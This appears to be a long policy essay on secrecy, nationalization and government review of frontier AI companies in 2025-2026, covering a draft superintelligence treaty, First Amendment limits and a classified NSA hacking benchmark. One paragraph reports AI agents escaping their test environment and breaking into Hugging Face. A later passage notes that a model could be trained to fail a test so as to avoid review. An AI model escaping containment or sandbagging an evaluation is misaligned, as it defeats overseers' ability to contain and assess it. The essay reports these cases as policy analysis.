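In November 2025, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that has long warned that superintelligence could wipe out humanity, published a draft treaty that would restrict research more than Arnold proposed. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) proposed in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* that the United States and China lead a coalition to halt progress towards superintelligence, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to build it safely.

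The draft begins with limits on computing power. It bans training runs that use more than 10²⁴ arithmetic operations, about a quarter of what DeepSeek's R1 needed. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations require approval and monitoring, and smaller ones are unrestricted. Nobody may keep more than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside monitored buildings. Sixteen such chips cost about $500,000 in 2025 and would need two years to reach the upper limit.

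Like Gladstone's, these limits would weaken if research continued. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing power needed for a given result falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations to train today would take 10²² in a little over four years. Sixteen chips can perform 10²² operations in about a week, so a small group could by then legally train a model that the treaty had once forbidden, without telling anyone.

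A single discovery could bring that day much closer. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the transformer alone reduced the necessary computing power by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. Another discovery of that size would shorten the four years to about two and a half.

Article VIII is the draft's answer. It restricts research that would "materially advance toward ASI", meaning artificial superintelligence, or make the treaty harder to verify. It covers better ways of training general-purpose models, ways of spreading training over many small sites, and improvements in the design and manufacture of AI chips. An international body would sort this research into two groups:

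- **Controlled research** could continue, but governments would monitor it and make it available to the international body for review.
- **Prohibited research** would have to stop. Member states could not conduct it or allow anyone else to, and could not assist it by funding, teaching or publishing.

In the draft, the body "classifies" research only in the sense of sorting it. Prohibited research would not continue in secret the way some weapons research does.

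Article VIII allows researchers to develop AI for particular uses, such as medical diagnosis and drug discovery, as long as the work does not advance general abilities. This distinction would be difficult to maintain. Google's researchers designed the transformer to translate between languages, and an official applying Article VIII in 2017 might well have approved it as work on a specific application.

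Scher and colleagues cite as precedents the Atomic Energy Act's "born secret" rule, secrecy orders on patents, and the export rules that treated encryption software as a weapon until 1996. These laws show that the American government has restricted privately produced knowledge, but the Atomic Energy Act kept weapons research secret so that Americans could continue it. Another of their precedents, a 1975 conference of biologists at Asilomar, California, is closer to what they want because it produced guidelines that ruled out certain dangerous experiments. Those guidelines were voluntary, however, and the scientists who followed them had helped write them.

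The two proposals' aims differ most clearly if an American researcher accidentally discovers a way to train models with a tenth of the computing power. Arnold would make the method a state secret, so that cleared Americans could use it and China could not. Under the treaty, an American agency would contain the discovery and report it to the international body, where China would have a representative, and nobody would be allowed to use it. In Arnold's system, that report would be a disastrous leak. Scher and colleagues openly accept that their agreement "cedes the U.S. technological lead in AI" and that inspections might expose sensitive information.

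The international body would in time collect reports of the best unused methods in the world. A member that left the treaty could take whatever its representatives had learned. Scher and colleagues suggest dividing up sensitive information, as intelligence agencies do. This would reduce the danger, but officials who saw too little might not recognize a prohibited method.

Enforcement would depend on watching people, which is harder than watching chips. Article IX would allow American and Chinese officials to interview researchers, track where they work and place auditors in some organizations. Scher and colleagues put the technical staff of the top AI companies at about 5,000 and guess that only hundreds are critical to progress. But about 70,000 people attend the leading AI conferences, and millions have some technical knowledge of AI. The draft's commentary concedes that a few people trying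 an unusual approach on ordinary computers might escape notice. It suggests severe penalties, but also good new jobs for researchers who lose theirs, like those Western governments arranged for Soviet nuclear scientists in the 1990s.

Scher and colleagues call restricting research "normally a bad idea" and expect the complaint that their treaty would encourage authoritarian government. They reply that the present course is worse, since it might leave between one and ten people in control of superintelligence. They also argue that even a 10% chance of human extinction justifies extreme measures. Most people who accepted that estimate would probably agree, but someone who put the chance at one in a million would have little reason to let officials decide what a university may teach about machine learning. They write that neither government was worried enough in 2025 to sign, so they also describe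 smaller steps that could build up to the treaty.

### What American courts would allow

Both proposals would need laws that American courts might strike down. Mark and Scher (2025) examined the legal obstacles in *Governing AI R&D*, two months before the treaty appeared. They say they do not endorse making research classification a priority, but they call it a sound policy, and Scher later co-wrote the treaty. Their doubts about the legality of classification deserve some weight, because they would have preferred it to face few legal obstacles.

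The government would first need new powers. Mark and Scher conclude that no federal agency may classify private AI research today, and that only Congress can change this. In 2022 the Supreme Court ruled that agencies need clear authorization from Congress before they decide questions of major economic or political importance, and AI surely raises such questions. The Defense Production Act is a poor substitute for a new law because Congress wrote it to secure supplies for national defence, not to restrict what people know.

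Even with a new law, officials might act too slowly. Under the ordinary procedure, an important rule can spend 90 days in White House review, 60 days open to public comment and another 90 days in final review, a total of eight months, not counting the time to write it. At the rate RAND's researchers cited, the computing power needed for a given result halves in that time. Mark and Scher want Congress to exempt AI secrecy rules from these steps, which would speed up the process but remove a chance for outsiders to object.

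The First Amendment's protection of free speech is the more serious obstacle. A law that stopped researchers from publishing their own findings would be a prior restraint, a government ban on speech before it happens, and courts presume that such bans are unconstitutional. In 1971, the Supreme Court refused to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a history of the Vietnam War, even though the documents were classified. To justify a ban, the government has to show that publication would cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable" damage.

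A court has applied this test to the "born secret" rule only once. In 1979 a federal judge stopped a magazine, The Progressive, from publishing an article on how a hydrogen bomb works. The government dropped the case after a newspaper published similar material, so the Supreme Court never ruled on it. Mark and Scher point out that the government could at least show what a hydrogen bomb does. They thought the government had no comparable evidence about AI in 2025, and advised lawmakers to avoid blanket bans and restrict only research that would cause the kind of harm the test requires.

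Arnold's main reason for secrecy fits this test poorly. If an American publishes a better training method, China may catch up over the following months, but a judge might not consider that damage immediate or irreparable. The government would have a stronger case against publishing a method that let anyone build a biological weapon with a home computer. Article VIII might be even harder to defend than Arnold's proposal, because it would cover teaching and publishing in a whole field of research. Signing a treaty would not help, since American courts put the Constitution above treaties.

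Mark and Scher think the First Amendment probably protects training algorithms, because people write, read and discuss them, but probably doesn't protect weights, which are machine instructions that no human reads. If so, the government would have a stronger legal position for restricting weights, which companies can already lock up, than for restricting training methods, which leak most easily.

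Prosecuting leaks would also be awkward, because a public trial can force the government to confirm or reveal more secrets. Officials therefore often prefer to punish leakers quietly. At the House Judiciary Committee's hearing, Villasenor described a similar problem for companies. He thought a company could own a trade secret in an algorithm that its AI had developed and none of its staff understood, but to sue someone for stealing it, the company would have to work out what the algorithm was and describe it to the court.

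The constitutional problem is much smaller for people who have agreed to keep secrets. In 1980 the Supreme Court upheld a contract that required former CIA officer Frank Snepp to submit his writing for review before publication. A government that hired AI companies and cleared their staff, as Aschenbrenner expected, could bind them in the same way. It would have far more trouble silencing a university researcher who had signed nothing and worked out a classified method independently.

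## Calls to nationalize AI companies, 2026

Arnold's system and the draft treaty would have restricted what people could know and publish. In 2026 the public argument was mostly about who should own the AI companies and who could give them orders. A dispute over a military contract revived that argument in February.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

Anthropic supplied its Claude models to the government, including for classified work. According to The Cairo Review, it ruled out two uses, mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, objected to a supplier setting such limits. In *Can You Nationalize a Frontier AI Lab?*, jhallard, who spent a few years in technical work at a frontier lab, writes that the Pentagon threatened to use the Defense Production Act to make Anthropic change its terms, and then designated the company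 a supply-chain risk.

The two measures are hard to reconcile. The act helps the government get things it needs, while the designation is meant for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems or spy on them, so using both would imply that Claude was both indispensable and too dangerous to buy. It is also unclear how the act could have applied. Past governments mostly used it to get more of a physical product, such as titanium or, during the Covid-19 pandemic, medical supplies. The government can describe a ventilator when it orders one, but if it ordered a version of Claude that never refused a military task, the company would have to train a model that did not yet exist, and nobody could specify in advance exactly how it should behave.

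The two sides disagreed about what the military could use Claude for, and classifying the model's weights would not have settled that. Claude was already in use on classified systems and, like o3 at Los Alamos, remained a commercial product.

In March Alex Karp, the chief executive of the military software company Palantir, told a summit held by Andreessen's firm that the industry was bringing nationalization on itself. He thought the government would nationalize AI companies if they both threatened white-collar jobs and refused to help the military. Wilkins reports in *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* that Elon Musk called this a "good point". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said around the same time that it might be better if building AGI were "a government project", though he did not think this likely "on the current trajectory".

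Karp has an interest in the matter, because Palantir does better when AI companies cooperate with the Pentagon. But when he repeated the warning in June, he put more weight on jobs. He complained that companies were crediting AI for layoffs they had made for other reasons, and said he had been telling other executives for six months that "we're going to be nationalized". Aschenbrenner had expected the government to step in because of foreign spies and frightening new AI abilities, whereas Karp expected it to respond to voters angry about layoffs. Those voters have no particular reason to want AI research kept secret.

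### Shares for the public

On 2 June Senator Bernie Sanders announced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, under which the largest AI companies would pay a one-time tax of 50% of their stock, in shares. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that a public fund would hold the shares, pay dividends to Americans, and have votes and board seats. Sanders wrote that the government could use this power to block decisions that might harm Americans.

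Suppose a company has 100 million shares and pays the tax by issuing new ones. To give the fund half the company, it must issue another 100 million. An employee who owned 1% would then own 0.5%. If the company later sold 20 million more shares to pay for computing, the fund's stake would fall to about 45%. The fund would still be by far the largest shareholder, but the public's stake would keep shrinking as long as the company sold new shares to investors.

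As Sanders presented it, the bill would still let companies decide how secret to keep their weights and research. The fund's half of a company's stock would probably not bring the company's methods under the existing classification order, because the methods belong to the company, not to its shareholders. But the fund could use its votes to push the company towards classified government contracts, which might make classification easier.

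The fund would also have a financial reason to oppose openness and safety measures. A company that published its best weights would lose paying customers, and half the loss would fall on the public. If officials delayed a dangerous model and the company's value fell by $20 billion, the government's own fund would lose $10 billion.

Altman had been promoting a milder version for over a year. He first pitched a government stake to Trump in early 2025, according to a report by the news site NOTUS cited in Ma (2026), *Former AI czar calls Sanders’ proposal for government equity a ‘stupidity tax’*. In the recent talks, companies would give up shares voluntarily, and the returns would go to public purposes such as payments to households. Tech Times' *Trump Says The US Government May Take Equity Stakes In OpenAI* (2026) describes a fund to which OpenAI would donate shares and reports that Anthropic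 was "sitting it out". A company might reasonably prefer giving away a small stake now to losing half its shares later. Owning shares in OpenAI would also give the government a reason to want the company to succeed.

Trump spoke favourably of the idea on 5 June. He told reporters that "pieces could be given to the American public", making the public a partner in the companies, and that people would then like AI better. He did not mention secrecy in his reported remarks. By the Cato Institute's count, his administration already held stakes in about 20 companies, including the chipmaker Intel. Lichtenberg doubted that the public would get much for its shares, and called a stake in companies losing so much money "a bailout in a blazer". In internal documents, OpenAI projected a loss of $14 billion for 2026.

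### National laboratories that publish

In August the security expert Bruce Schneier and Nathan Sanders also pointed to finances, arguing in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that the two companies might never make a lasting profit. Their models are expensive to train and out of date within months, and rivals give away models that are only slightly worse. If investors abandoned the companies, Schneier and Sanders wrote, the government should "catch the companies as they fall".

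It would then split the companies in two. Public agencies resembling the national laboratories would design the models, with Congress overseeing them. Local or regional utilities would run the data centres, under rules about what they could charge. The government would end the practice of training ever larger models to impress investors and pay researchers at civil service rates.

Schneier and Sanders's proposal is the only one of the year's main ownership proposals that would clearly make AI more open. They wanted the most important models to become "open, transparent and responsive" to the public. But a national laboratory isn't necessarily open; much of the work at Los Alamos is classified. They also don't say whether the models' weights would be published. By August, Anthropic was keeping its Mythos model from the general public because of the model's hacking abilities. A public agency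 that took over such a model would have to choose between openness and safety, and if it answered to Congress, it would probably face strong pressure to restrict access.

Some readers of Schneier's blog objected that the current administration would use a state AI company for authoritarian control. Schneier and Sanders rely on democratic oversight to prevent this, but that oversight depends on Congress's willingness to exercise it.

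Schneier and Sanders's proposal depends on a crash, which has not happened so far. Hot Air's *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile post on a conservative blog, says that Anthropic has since sold shares to the public at a valuation of about $1.5 trillion. Buying the company at that price would cost more than seven times the annual federal research budget, which Schneier and Sanders put at $200 billion.

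### Sacks and the critics of ownership

David Sacks, who had by then left his post as Trump's AI adviser, replied to Senator Sanders before Trump spoke to reporters on 5 June. He blamed the bill's appeal on Altman and Dario Amodei for frightening people with predictions of mass unemployment, and said he could "almost support the Sanders proposal as a stupidity tax". But he opposed it because he thought state ownership would speed up a "corporate-government fusion" that had already begun. He thought conservatives should fear a central government AI even more than a central bank digital currency, because it could "rewrite history", carry out mass surveillance of Americans and make benefits depend on approved behaviour. He warned that the United States might beat China and still end up with a Chinese-style social credit system.

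Sacks's warning is strongest against a single state project. The Sanders bill would leave several companies competing, although one shareholder would own half of each. That ownership would still weaken the government's independence as a regulator. But the Pentagon put heavy pressure on Anthropic without owning any shares, so preventing government ownership is not much protection by itself. If Sacks is right about the danger, secrecy would make it worse, because outsiders could not tell what officials had asked the AI to do.

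Other critics objected on principle. Adam Thierer, in the R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), pointed out that every major technology eventually prompts calls for central management in the name of safety, jobs or shared wealth. Mike Masnick, in Techdirt's *The Party That Screams About The Evils Of Socialism Wants To Nationalize* (2026), mainly criticized the hypocrisy of Republicans who had spent years calling Democrats socialists.

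### Would a seized laboratory keep working?

The most detailed practical objection is jhallard's. It does not depend on the law, since the writer assumes that a determined government will find a legal way to get what it wants, and asks what it would then have. The answer is a thought experiment based on the Anthropic dispute:

1. The government compels a company to hand over its current model. Within a quarter, competitors have something better.
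2. It demands the newest model, which refuses some military tasks. The refusals come from training, so officials can't simply switch them off.
3. It forces the company to retrain the model. The work takes twice as long as usual, because people stop working late and start protecting themselves with paperwork. Three or four senior researchers resign, and their teams need reorganizing.
4. Investors take fright, and the company can no longer pay for the computing power it has promised to buy. The government guarantees its debts in return for board seats and more classified work. The clearance rules then divide the staff into people who can and can't talk to each other.

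In this scenario, the government ends up controlling a company that has fallen behind. The early steps are believable. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, as Epoch AI estimated, then four months after a seizure anyone could download a model about as good as the seized one.

The later steps depend on the researchers having somewhere better to go. They can easily leave one seized company for its American rivals, but if the government took over all the leading companies at once, they would have to join a small start-up, move abroad or stop working on frontier AI. Some might also want to stay. Many scientists at wartime Los Alamos put up with fences, censored mail and army rule because they believed in the project's purpose. A government that took over a laboratory to remove limits on surveillance could not count on that kind of loyalty.

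By the same argument, ownership could lead to secrecy, because the state can't seize what researchers know along with the computers. A government that had just paid for a laboratory would be tempted to classify its methods so that researchers who left could not legally use them. It could threaten those researchers with prison for telling a rival, but it could not make them come up with good ideas for the government.

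jhallard thinks this protection may not last. A laboratory that depends on 200 irreplaceable researchers breaks when the government squeezes it. If AI systems take over most of the research, the same laboratory might depend on 15 executives, and governments know how to put pressure on executives. A patient government could then wait and take control later at much less cost. That would also make secrecy easier, since fewer people would know the methods.

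### What might push Washington or Beijing

The Cairo Review expects the United States to keep gaining control over AI companies without taking ownership of them. Companies would first report to the government and let it test their models. Officials would then get a say over training runs and releases, and might restrict who can have the model weights. Classified development, secure facilities and priority for chips and electricity would follow. The government would take over a company only if all these measures failed, or in a crisis. Secrecy would therefore come before government ownership and might make ownership unnecessary.

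The article lists four things that could push Washington further: a model that crosses a widely recognized danger threshold, for example in hacking or biology; a training run that officials learn about too late; armed forces that can't operate without the models; and a shock from abroad, such as a Chinese breakthrough. In the second case, a company's own secrecy would cause the alarm, which is a reason for the government to demand information. A Chinese breakthrough is a weaker argument for classification than it might seem, because methods China has already found are no longer worth hiding from it.

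The article also mentions a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn that refers to "potential nationalization or other strategic measures" for superintelligence. It treats the phrase as a sign of emergency planning, not an immediate policy.

Beijing has less need to seize AI companies. It can already steer them through licences, party channels, state purchases and access to state-owned computing, and a takeover might drive off the engineers it depends on. It might go further if an essential company resisted its guidance, or after a serious accident or political scandal involving a model. War over Taiwan, an American breakthrough or Chinese laboratories' use of foreign computing could also push it to do so.

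An American breakthrough could therefore lead China to tighten state control of its laboratories, and a Chinese breakthrough could lead the United States to do the same. Each government would probably see the other's response as preparation for war. Secrecy makes this more likely, because neither side can check what the other is doing. For this reason, the article argued that Washington was unwise to keep its model evaluations classified.

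### After the summer's incidents with AI agents

In July, OpenAI's agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, escaped their test environment and broke into the software platform Hugging Face. NPR's *Why are the people building the most powerful AI so worried* (2026) reports that investigators found more than 1,000 agents involved in escapes over several months. These escapes seemed as likely as anything to produce a demand to lock frontier AI away under state guard, as Hogarth and Hammond had proposed in 2023.

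The best-known responses asked for other measures. Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September, wanted American companies to agree to slow down. Mawson (2026), in *Rogue AI agents spark calls for jail time*, describes demands for tougher regulation and prison for developers. Two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI wanted a federal body to investigate AI accidents as the National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes. According to Common Dreams' *'Urgency Is Real'*, this body could demand documents and testimony, and the law would protect some confidential information. The researchers wanted more disclosure, and complained that outsiders had been able to examine the July incident only with OpenAI's consent.

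Foreign copying of American models did not lead to a public call to classify them either. In September the FBI and two other agencies accused Chinese companies of using distillation on an "industrial scale", and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent threatened the companies with sanctions, according to CNN's *US claims Chinese AI firms are carrying out ‘industrial-scale’ theft*. In a joint report in November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found that much of China's apparent progress rested on abilities extracted from American models. It proposed raising the cost of such extraction, sharing warnings and building an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models. The report has a classified annex, but classifying American models was not among its main aims. The committee also complained that the country lacked a competitive open-weight model, which suggests the opposite policy.

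The journalist Spencer Ackerman used the strongest language. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), he called AI "a weapon of mass destruction" that could not be left to oligarchs. If Congress took that literally, it might extend the "born secret" rule to AI, but Ackerman was objecting to the owners. He attacked a draft bill from Anthropic under which, by his account, regulators would block a model only if it threatened to kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.

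In *Why we need a TVA for AI*, Kim uses the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power company, as a model for public control of computing, electricity and data. Kim lists AI for codebreaking and national defence among the candidates for government involvement, and officials would want to keep such AI secret. He also mentions non-voting public shares and "golden shares", which would let a government veto decisions that endangered the public even if it didn't own the company.

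On 30 November the companies asked for limits. Amodei proposed letting the government block training runs and releases, and requiring companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next. Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman wanted shared limits on how far AI could surpass people, according to Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of an Axios article.

Amodei's plan includes mandatory tests of how well companies protect their weights and algorithmic secrets. This is a change from March 2025, when Anthropic asked for no specific protection of algorithmic secrets. The proposal falls under compulsory security rules, the third step on the scale. Companies would show sensitive material to regulators or independent evaluators without necessarily publishing it, much as Helen Toner had suggested to Congress. They would still own their secrets.

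Sacks called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that big companies would use rules to keep out small ones. He argued that a large laboratory can easily pay to test one family of models, but a business that builds many small custom models can't. He has a point about cost. Congress could address it by exempting small models, though those can also be dangerous once anyone can download and alter them. Hot Air complained that the outside auditors would come from a circle of people whom Anthropic and its founders fund. By the end of November, Congress had not passed any such law.

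### A request from the National Security Agency

In early December, the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their research on cryptography and leave any further work to a small team at each company that coordinated with the agency. The reported request, which concerned codebreaking, was the nearest thing to government secrecy over private AI research. Faisal (2026) notes in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports* that neither the agency nor the companies had confirmed it.

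On 30 November Anthropic published an attack on a type of encryption designed to resist quantum computers. The attack is harmless in practice, because it needs a quantum computer with more parts than there are atoms in the observable universe. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that the company had shown drafts to independent cryptographers and the government. On 2 December the NSA urged the operators of sensitive networks to adopt stronger encryption immediately. According to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*, an official said this warning concerned a different discovery, which AI companies had disclosed privately. Three government offices said jointly that recent advances posed no "immediate and widespread threat".

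There is a good case for temporary secrecy when someone finds a way to break a widely used code, because people need time to replace it before criminals and foreign spies learn the method. The secrecy can end once they have replaced it. Secrecy about training methods has no such natural end, since a better method stays useful to a rival until someone improves on it.

Unless the companies did the work under a government contract, the NSA would also depend on their voluntary cooperation with the reported request, as it had depended on mathematicians' cooperation in the early 1980s. But now, if a company's ordinary model is good enough at mathematics to find such a weakness, limiting the research to a few employees will not stop a customer from asking the model the same question.

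## The government's secret review of frontier models, 2026

The NSA already had an official role in judging frontier models when it reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research. President Trump gave it that role in June 2026, in an executive order calling for a secret test of how well new models can hack. Over the following months his administration forced Anthropic to withdraw its two most powerful models for nearly three weeks, got OpenAI to delay one of its own, and finished a set of rules for reviewing new models that it refused to publish. No public document shows that the administration has classified a company's weights or research.

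### Executive Order 14409

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, about two months after Anthropic announced that its new Mythos model was exceptionally good at hacking. Most of the order is about defending computers. It tells agencies to secure their own systems and to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get better security tools, including frontier models where appropriate. Section 3 of the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) deals with the release of new models.

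That section gave the Treasury, the NSA and the government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, 60 days to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for measuring a model's hacking abilities. The process also sets the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The government may share its assessments with developers "as appropriate", so officials can also withhold them.

The director of the NSA, an intelligence agency, decides which models the review covers, after consulting the National Cyber Director, the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others. Read literally, the executive order lets the director choose the threshold for coverage. The law firm Cooley's *AI Executive Order Creates Voluntary Framework for Frontier Models* (2026) takes it to mean that the director also decides whether each model is covered.

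The agencies also had to design a voluntary framework that would let developers ask whether a model they were still building would be covered. Developers could also give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before releasing it to "other trusted partners". They could work with officials to choose those partners, who would use the early access to strengthen the security of critical infrastructure.

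The 30 days therefore come before the first limited release, and the public may wait longer. If a company gave the government the full 30 days and its partners another two weeks, the public would get the model about six weeks after it was ready. An earlier, unsigned draft allowed 90 days, according to IAPP's *Unpacking the White House executive order on frontier AI cybersecurity*. With the same two weeks for partners, the public would have waited about fifteen weeks, nearly as long as the four months by which the best open-weight models trailed closed ones.

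Government access comes with conditions covering confidentiality, use, disclosure, intellectual property and the risk of disloyal insiders. These mainly protect the company's secrets from leaking through the government. The section states that nothing in it authorizes compulsory licensing or approval of new models. On paper, the review is therefore a form of security help, the first step on the scale.

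Brianna Rosen of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which had asked for classified tests in 2025, welcomed the government's tests as a step towards managing AI's security risks more systematically. Lawyers noted that the secrecy gave officials wide discretion. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) warned that the government might widen or narrow its review without telling the public or consulting anyone. Cooley, another law firm, contrasted the secret benchmark with the European Union's AI Act, whose criteria for classifying AI systems by risk are public.

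### What the June memorandum protects

On 5 June Trump signed a national security memorandum that replaced President Biden's from October 2024. The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the Pentagon, the Department of Energy, the director of national intelligence and the NSA 120 days to form partnerships with "willing private-sector companies". Under the memorandum's wording, companies can decline the protection for frontier models that DiMolfetta described.

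Agencies could share intelligence about threats with these companies, run joint exercises to find weaknesses, help vet staff and strengthen the security of data centres. The memorandum names distillation as one of the threats. Agencies could also support security research too demanding for the private sector alone, and give the kind of technical support that defence contractors get. OpenAI and Anthropic had asked for much of this in March 2025. These measures all fall on the first two steps of the scale, with no minimum standard for companies to meet and no penalty for refusing help.

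The public text provides for a classified annex within 90 days. It doesn't classify any company's weights or research, and it doesn't single out training methods for protection.

The memorandum could still lead the government to keep the weights of its own models secret. Agencies may customize commercial models or build their own when they can't use an ordinary product for security reasons, and some of these models might be trained on classified data. The memorandum also calls for a plan to build high-security computing facilities, where agencies could run them.

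Trump was more forceful about government control than about secrecy. His memorandum, issued after the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over military uses of Claude, requires agencies to make sure that no company can disable an AI system the armed forces depend on, or substantially change it without the government's approval. Agencies must generally end contracts with companies that repeatedly act against the memorandum's policies, though they can grant exceptions for up to a year.

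### Anthropic's models go offline

On 12 June, ten days after the executive order ruled out compulsory licensing, the Commerce Department applied export controls to Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic had been selling Fable to the public and offering Mythos only to selected partners through a programme called Project Glasswing. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress, calls this use of export controls unprecedented.

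The government's order concerned access by foreign nationals. American export law can apply even within the United States, because giving a foreigner controlled technology there may count as exporting it to that person's home country. A company selling subscriptions usually knows a customer's email address and credit card but not their citizenship, so it can't quickly block only foreigners. This would explain why Americans also lost access to Fable.

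According to *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*, in the AI policy newsletter Transformer, the decision apparently followed a report from Amazon of a jailbreak, a way of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The decision did not come from the new classified test, which agencies still had until 1 August to develop. Transformer objected that the government had no agreed threshold for withdrawing a model and was using export law for something it was not designed to do. It added that, given the government's earlier quarrel with Anthropic, outsiders could hardly tell whether officials were worried about safety or wanted to hurt the company.

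The two models came back online after weeks of talks between the government and Anthropic, according to Reporter.gr's *Ο Τραμπ παίρνει στα χέρια του την «πύλη» της τεχνητής νοημοσύνης*, a Greek article based on CNBC's reporting. De Mooy (2026) writes in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that the models were offline for nineteen days. She points out that officials had not published criteria for the shutdown or a process for reinstatement, and that organizations that had built services on the models lost access without warning.

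The suspension restricted who could use the models but didn't classify them. If the government had classified the weights, Anthropic's engineers would have needed clearances to keep working on them, and sharing them with an uncleared colleague could have been a crime. Under the suspension, customers could still talk about what Fable had done for them in May. Anthropic kept its weights and methods and could earn money from them again once the government relented.

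The next case was OpenAI's GPT-5.6, which the company previewed on 26 June to a small group of partners it had already identified to the government. The company said it was limiting the launch at the government's request, and Sam Altman called this "bad news". On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light" for a general release.

Lee (2026), in *The US now has a de facto model licensing system*, writes that people in the industry had wondered whether Anthropic was a special case, and that the GPT-5.6 episode showed it was not. *What Should Be Done* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2026) says the two episodes confirmed its writer's prediction, made when Trump signed the order, that the voluntary programme would work as compulsory approval.

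A White House official denied to CNBC that the government approves or rejects releases, and said that companies still decide when and how widely to release a model. This accurately describes the law. Adam Conner, who wrote the Center for American Progress article, replies that the controls on Anthropic work as a threat to every other developer. OpenAI's statement shows that it limited the launch because officials asked it to. Conner infers that OpenAI agreed out of fear of export controls, which is reasonable because it had seen a competitor lose its two best models two weeks earlier.

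### The unpublished framework

The agencies finished the voluntary framework in early August, and the White House decided not to publish it. It was still unpublished in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

Most of what the public knows about the rules comes from leaks. The Blaze's *Trump writes new rules to stop rogue AI* (2026) summarizes what three people connected with the order told Axios. The review covers closed models that could endanger national security and exempts open ones. Companies place a new model in a secure environment where several officials can access it, and the companies' own employees face limits on using it during the 30 days. Both the test and the framework are classified. Politico's sources added that the review would cover only the most advanced American models and leave out cheaper ones.

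The limit on employees would be the most intrusive of these rules. AI companies use their newest models to write code and run experiments, so a month without one could slow their research as well as their sales. The limit would also give the government some say over which employees may work with their company's own model, which otherwise happens only under classification. But the report is second-hand, the executive order contains no such limit, and a company that agreed to one would do so voluntarily and for a month at most.

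The Blaze also objected that a 30-day pause gives China time to catch up or to steal from American companies. If a company's researchers can keep working during the pause, the company loses sales but little progress. The pause also delays foreign competitors from copying the model by distillation, because they can't query it for another month. The objection is much stronger if employees can't use the model either.

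The exemption for open models is consistent with the administration's support for them in its AI Action Plan, but it excludes from review the releases that nobody can reverse. The government could suspend Fable only because Anthropic ran the model on computers the company controlled.

De Mooy wants reviewers to consider whether a developer plans to publish the weights. The Center for American Progress expects that presidents may need a temporary power to restrict models, including open-weight ones, but wants Congress to require disclosure and allow appeals to the courts. The secret threshold would make it hard to extend the review in either way. OpenAI can ask the NSA whether its model is covered, but a university group about to publish a model might not know to ask. The review would also miss Chinese developers. One of them, Moonshot, released Kimi K3 in July, which came close to the best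 American models on independent tests and reportedly beat them on some.

### Secret rules, private weights

The government could make the test secret without a new law because it wrote the test. But lending officials a copy of a model would not normally put the model under the government control that the classification order requires, because the order defines control in terms of the agency where the information originated, and the weights originated at the company.

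| Information | Who holds it | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Questions and scoring of the hacking test | Government | Classified |
| Threshold for a "covered" model | Government | Part of the classified process |
| Terms of the voluntary framework | Government, and at least some people at participating companies | Unpublished, and reportedly classified |
| The government's findings about a model | Government, and the developer where officials see fit | Probably classified in part |
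| Model weights | Company | Company property; the company may publish them |
| Training methods | Company | Company property, protected as trade secrets |

The fourth row is where government and company secrets are most likely to get mixed up. Suppose the NSA finds that a model can break into a common type of power station equipment. That finding is classified. If the company's engineers discover the same thing in their own tests, their result belongs to the company, and they can warn the manufacturer. An engineer without a clearance could discuss the company's result freely, but one with a clearance who has seen both results might hesitate, for fear of confirming the classified one.

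Hickok (2026) notes in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order* that developers without clearances might not learn how their own models scored. Neither would many of the security staff at critical infrastructure companies, although the order is meant to help them. If the framework is classified, as Axios reported, some employees may also be unable to read the rules their company agreed to follow.

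### What would publication give away?

Hickok accepts one reason for secrecy, that a published test would show adversaries which attacks the government can detect. Developers could also train a model on published questions, or train it to fail them and so avoid the review. These are good reasons to hide the questions and the scoring.

A columnist for the news site Semafor offered a broader defence. The columnist conceded that nobody would trust a secret process for approving medicines or testing cars, but argued that the government isn't hiding a proper safety test, because nobody yet knows how to certify an AI model as safe. In the columnist's view, the review is really there to give the government a head start on what is coming. That could help it attack other countries' computers and defend American ones, work it would want to keep private anyway.

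The two uses of a head start can conflict. Suppose a new model finds a flaw in software that half the world's banks use. The NSA can tell the manufacturer, which repairs the software, or it can keep quiet and use the flaw to spy on foreign banks, leaving American banks exposed if someone else finds it. The executive order set up a clearinghouse to coordinate repairs, but it doesn't settle which use takes priority. The government has faced this choice for years with flaws that its own hackers find. In 2017 it published the rules agencies use to decide whether to disclose such flaws, but kept most individual decisions secret.

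That precedent suggests the government could publish the framework without losing its head start, which comes from seeing the model first and from what officials find in it. Disclosing how long a review may last or who hears an appeal would not help anyone attack an American bank.

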